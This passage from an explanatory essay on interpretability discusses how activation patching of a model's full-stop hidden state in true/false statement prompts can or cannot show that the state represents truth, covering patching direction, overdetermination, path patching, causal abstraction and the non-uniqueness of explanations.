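| Toronto, unmodified | On | On | TRUE | TRUE |

Copying the true state into the false prompt tests whether the full-stop signal is sufficient to produce TRUE while the word signal stays off. Copying the false state into the true prompt tests whether the full-stop signal is necessary, by checking if the model still answers TRUE when that signal is removed and the word signal stays on.

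The full-stop signal is sufficient but not necessary if either signal is enough, and necessary but not sufficient if the model needs both. If it needs both, copying either signal alone into the Chicago prompt fails. A researcher who took each failure to mean that the information was elsewhere would rule out the only two routes that carry it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases to advise which direction to patch in. Copying from true to false finds every part of a circuit where either signal is enough, and copying from false to true finds every part of a circuit that needs both.

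Marks and Tegmark copied hidden states only from true statements into false ones. Their sweep could therefore have missed a state that the model needs but that never changes the verdict on its own. It also gives no evidence that the model needs the full stop's state. They later subtracted a truth direction from the states of true statements, which comes closer to a test of necessity.

### Sums that look like gates

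Signals in a real model are rarely either on or off, and their effects often add. Suppose the log-probability difference D is −3 with neither signal, and each signal adds 2.5. D is then −0.5 with one signal and +2 with both. Copying the full stop from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt leaves the answer at FALSE, while copying it from Chicago into Toronto changes Toronto's answer to FALSE. Judging by the answers alone, the model seems to need both signals to answer TRUE.

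Suppose a different set of labelled examples raises D by 1 in every run, so the three values become −2, +0.5 and +3. The copy into the Chicago prompt now flips the answer and the opposite copy doesn't. Either signal alone now seems to be enough, even though the two signals work as they did before.

The normalized effects would show how the model combines the two signals. If the signals add up, the effect is 0.5 in both directions, whatever the starting value. If either signal is enough, the effect is 1 when patching from true to false and 0 when patching from false to true. If the model needs both, these values are reversed. A count of flips cannot distinguish the three cases, even with patching in both directions.

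### Causes that single patches miss

Philosophers of causation use the term "overdetermination" for the case in which either signal is enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. If we take away only one rock, whether Suzy's or Billy's, the bottle still breaks, so neither rock seems to have been the cause.

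In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. The counterpart in language models is a backup attention head, which becomes active when a researcher disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for how much of the main head's effect the backup replaces, which leaves about 30% to measure. The backup shows no effect until the researcher disables the main head.

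Mueller qualifies the rock example by noting that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected parallel contributions usually to add up, which leaves each of them detectable. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues later found in factual recall don't quite demonstrate it either, since the model may never use them without an intervention.

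Testing combinations of states would find redundant causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 12 positions and 32 layers has 384 cells and 73,536 pairs. Mueller suggests building sets greedily, and testing each component both by removing its signal where it is present and by inserting it where it is absent. For true-or-false statements, a few well-chosen sets, such as "Canada" and the full stop together, might be enough.

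Mueller also warns against joining separate effects into a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, replacing "Chicago" with "Boston" changes the full stop's state, and the verdict depends on that state. The verdict can still be FALSE for both cities, because the replacement may change only a part of the state that doesn't affect the verdict.

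### Passing information on without computing it

A hidden state can be sufficient for an answer even if the model did all the relevant computation elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize".

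If the target prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" alone does nothing either. Restoring the neuron brings back the answer because its stored value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, so it already includes their effects. In the opposite direction, disrupting any of these parts destroys the answer.

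The full stop's state after layer 12 likewise contains the results of everything that fed into it. The model may have compared the city with the country at "Canada" and copied the result to the full stop, or it may have made the comparison at the full stop itself. The patch would work equally well in either case. A flipped answer also doesn't show that the full stop stores the information for long, since later tokens might read it one layer after it arrives.

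Path patching can distinguish between some of these possibilities. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other connection unchanged. A researcher could replace only what the full stop receives from "Canada", and then only what the final colon receives from "Canada". If the first replacement changed the verdict and the second didn't, the information would be passing through the full stop.

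Measuring something other than the verdict can also help. Mueller did this when studying how Pythia 70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found a component that promotes the next number, but nothing earlier in the model seemed to produce it, because the search had kept only components that affected the output. When he repeated the search with that component's activity as the outcome, he found a sequence of earlier steps, from detectors for single numbers to detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing lists.

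The equivalent for truth judgements would be to patch earlier states and measure how far the full stop's state moves along a truth direction. This could show which earlier states the information at the full stop comes from, even if some of them have little effect on the final answer.

### What differs between Chicago and Toronto

A patch transfers only the differences between the source and target prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples based on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Patching between prompts that end in "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where it determines which fact to recall.

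The Chicago and Toronto prompts look like a similarly narrow pair because only one word differs. But that word changes at least four things that the full stop's state could represent:

- **Truth value:** the statement is false in one prompt and true in the other.
- **Association:** Toronto and Canada are closely associated, Chicago and Canada less so.
- **City:** the state may simply contain the name, which later layers compare with "Canada".
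- **Prepared answer:** the examples have shown that a label will follow, so the model may already have chosen the word TRUE.

Under all four readings, the Toronto state should push the Chicago verdict towards TRUE. Testing more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the average effect more certain but could not distinguish between the readings.

### Four tests for the four readings

A researcher could separate them by varying where the state comes from or how the target prompt asks for the answer. In each row of the table, the target ends with the Chicago statement and the patch replaces only the full stop's state. The other columns give the expected change in the verdict, assuming the model judges all the unmodified statements correctly.

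| Source and target | Truth value | Association | City | Prepared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: "The city of Toronto is not in Canada." | No move towards TRUE | Towards TRUE | Towards TRUE | No move towards TRUE |
| Source: "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." | Towards TRUE | Towards TRUE | No consistent change | Towards TRUE |
| Source: the Toronto prompt. Target: examples labelled X for true and Y for false | Towards X | Towards X | Towards X | No consistent change |
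| Source: the Toronto statement without any examples | Towards TRUE | Towards TRUE | Towards TRUE | No consistent change |

Each reading has a different pattern of results, but only the negated source separates truth from association. That row depends on the assumption that later layers get "not" from its own position and only the association between Toronto and Canada from the full stop. If the full stop's state also carries the negation, later layers could combine the two into the correct verdict, and the patch would appear to have transferred a truth value.

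The source prompt without examples works as a test because the words "This statement is:" come after the full stop and can't influence the hidden state there. Only the examples can indicate by that point that a label will be needed, so without them nothing before the full stop would lead the model to prepare one.

Using new labels tests only whether the model had prepared a specific word. If the model had prepared a more general "yes", later layers might still convert it into X, and the result would look the same as if the model had represented a truth value.

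### What related experiments suggest

Marks and Tegmark did not run these four swaps, but several experiments described earlier bear on the same predictions.

For negated statements, the evidence suggests that the model represents a mixture of truth and association that changes from layer to layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false plain statements is opposed to the one for negated statements in early layers, roughly at right angles to it around layer 12, and aligned with it in later layers.

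A little vector arithmetic shows why Marks and Tegmark's explanation, in which association gives way to truth, would produce a right angle on the way. Let t be the change in the hidden state that comes with truth, and a the change that comes with close association. True plain statements are also the closely associated ones, so they differ from false ones by t + a. For negated statements it is the other way round, and the difference is t − a. The dot product of these two differences is

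(t + a) · (t − a) = |t|² − |a|²

This is negative when association has the larger effect, zero when the effects are equal, and positive when truth has the larger effect, so the directions go from opposed to aligned as t grows relative to a. If this account is right, a patch at layer 12 transfers both kinds of information at about equal strength. But the separation doesn't show which kind the later layers use.

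Results differ in other models. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock's probe results fit the association reading better, but after supervised fine-tuning they fit the truth reading better. Du and colleagues ran sweeps on negated statements, but both prompts in each pair contained "not", so patching in an association signal would have the same effect as patching in a truth value if later layers reversed the signal correctly.

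A direction calculated from statements about cities also changed verdicts on Spanish translations, which is evidence against city-specific information as the full explanation. Truth and association both remain possible explanations, especially since a direction calculated from likely and unlikely text also changed verdicts.

These hidden states evidently contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is, though. Marks and Tegmark found that a probe trained on likely and unlikely text sorted the Spanish translations accurately but often did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be unlikely. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements sorted the translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. Marks and Tegmark leave open why the likelihood direction still changed so many verdicts.

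Marks and Tegmark found that a model's hidden states for true and false statements separate even when the prompt has no examples or request for a label. They appear to have calculated their truth directions from hidden states like these, and those directions changed verdicts in prompts with examples. An answer the model had already prepared can't explain this, although such an answer may add to the effect when examples are present.

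Laubrock's patching results in OLMo 2 support the same conclusion. Patching the statement's hidden states transferred most of the improvement from fine-tuning, even when the question came after the statement. However, the patches covered the whole statement, not just the full stop, and the result did not hold in Apertus.

The evidence on new labels is more mixed. Halawi and colleagues used letters as labels, and their results suggest that the model favours particular words early on. But Feldhus and colleagues could sometimes move a judgement from one answer format to another. Neither experiment patched the full stop of a factual statement, so neither shows how far the full stop's hidden state already encodes a particular answer word.

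Together, these results make it unlikely that the full stop's state matters only because it contains the city's name or a prepared answer. They separate truth from association less clearly, and how much each contributes probably depends on the model and the layer.

Even a clear result in favour of truth wouldn't distinguish truth from being widely believed or easy to verify, because Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements. Common misconceptions would provide a test, because they are widely believed but false. But a model may share the misconception, and a patch would then transfer what the model treats as true rather than what is true.

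### A stricter standard: causal abstraction

With causal abstraction, we can state exactly what it would mean for the full stop to represent truth. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another, then specifies which parts of the network correspond to each variable. The algorithm has to predict the network's behaviour during interventions as well as in ordinary runs.

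In their notation, L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates this into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The requirement is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its states, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. For true-or-false judgements, a simple algorithm has three variables:

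1. V is the truth value of the statement.
2. K records whether the examples use the labels normally or swap them.
3. W is the answer. With normal labels it is TRUE when the statement is true, and with swapped labels it is FALSE.

If the full stop's state represents V, copying it from any statement into another should have the same effect as setting V to the first statement's truth value. This should hold for every combination of source and target, but the flip from Toronto to Chicago tests only one. With 200 statements there are 40,000 combinations. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of combinations in which the network gives the predicted answer.

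This score should be compared with a baseline. If half the statements are true and the labels are normal, source and target have the same truth value in half of the combinations, so a patch that does nothing would score 50% in a model that judges every statement correctly. Patching the final colon at the last layer would score 100%, because copying its state copies the finished answer. To separate V from W, the researcher also has to vary K, by copying between prompts with normal and swapped labels.

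Even then, the conclusion depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with four inputs that checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then compares the results. A different circuit calculates the first equality and the final answer directly, without storing the second equality. But the first equality and the final answer together determine the second equality, so this circuit can be translated into the original one.

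The same applies to a model that stores the label scheme K and a prepared answer W. The truth value V matches W when the labels are normal and is the opposite of W when they are swapped. A translation that may use both K and W would therefore find a truth value in a model that stores the answer but not the truth value. Geiger and colleagues argue that a translation is best judged by how well the resulting explanation generalizes and predicts new cases.

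### When the translation is too flexible

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The most important are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it. A sufficiently complex translation can then act like a lookup table that identifies the input from the hidden state and selects a new state that gives the required answer.

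They also trained such translations on real networks. Each one transforms a hidden state, swaps part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, and transforms it back. They tested four sizes of Pythia. Only the two larger ones learned to name the recipient in a short text about two people, yet the non-linear translations matched the proposed algorithm to all four. They also matched it to untrained models with random weights, with 100% accuracy.

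Linear translations more closely followed what the 410-million-parameter model had learned, and they approached a perfect score only once training was complete. But even they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

The non-linear translations worked on new texts with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be central to judging such explanations. Their theorem proves that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

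The LLaMA-2 sweep largely avoids this problem because it copies the whole state unchanged, with no trained mapping that could have produced the effect. However, a whole state contains too much information to show which variable it represents. A difference in means is also fairly safe, since it is linear and calculated without using the model's verdicts. The objection is strongest for methods that adjust a mapping until the patched model gives the desired answers. A good test of those methods would use new topics and sentence forms.

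### Several explanations for one network

Even strict limits on the translation may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list all or nearly all the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

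Researchers first looked for parts of a network that could do its task without the rest. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 possible interpretations as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping states had exactly the predicted effects. They found such places for both algorithms, with 159 perfect mappings in total. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was.

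So even if the truth value scored perfectly for the full stop, a different account could score perfectly too. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different answers, as the negated source does for truth and association. If no such intervention exists, choosing one account over the other does not change any prediction about the verdict.

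Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it would be a problem if several explanations fit the same model. For predicting or controlling what the model does, several explanations may serve equally well. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Someone who wants to know what the model actually computes may find this unsatisfying. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

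It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so language models, which learn many tasks together, might have fewer interpretations than their size would suggest. But beyond four gates, the number no longer changed significantly.
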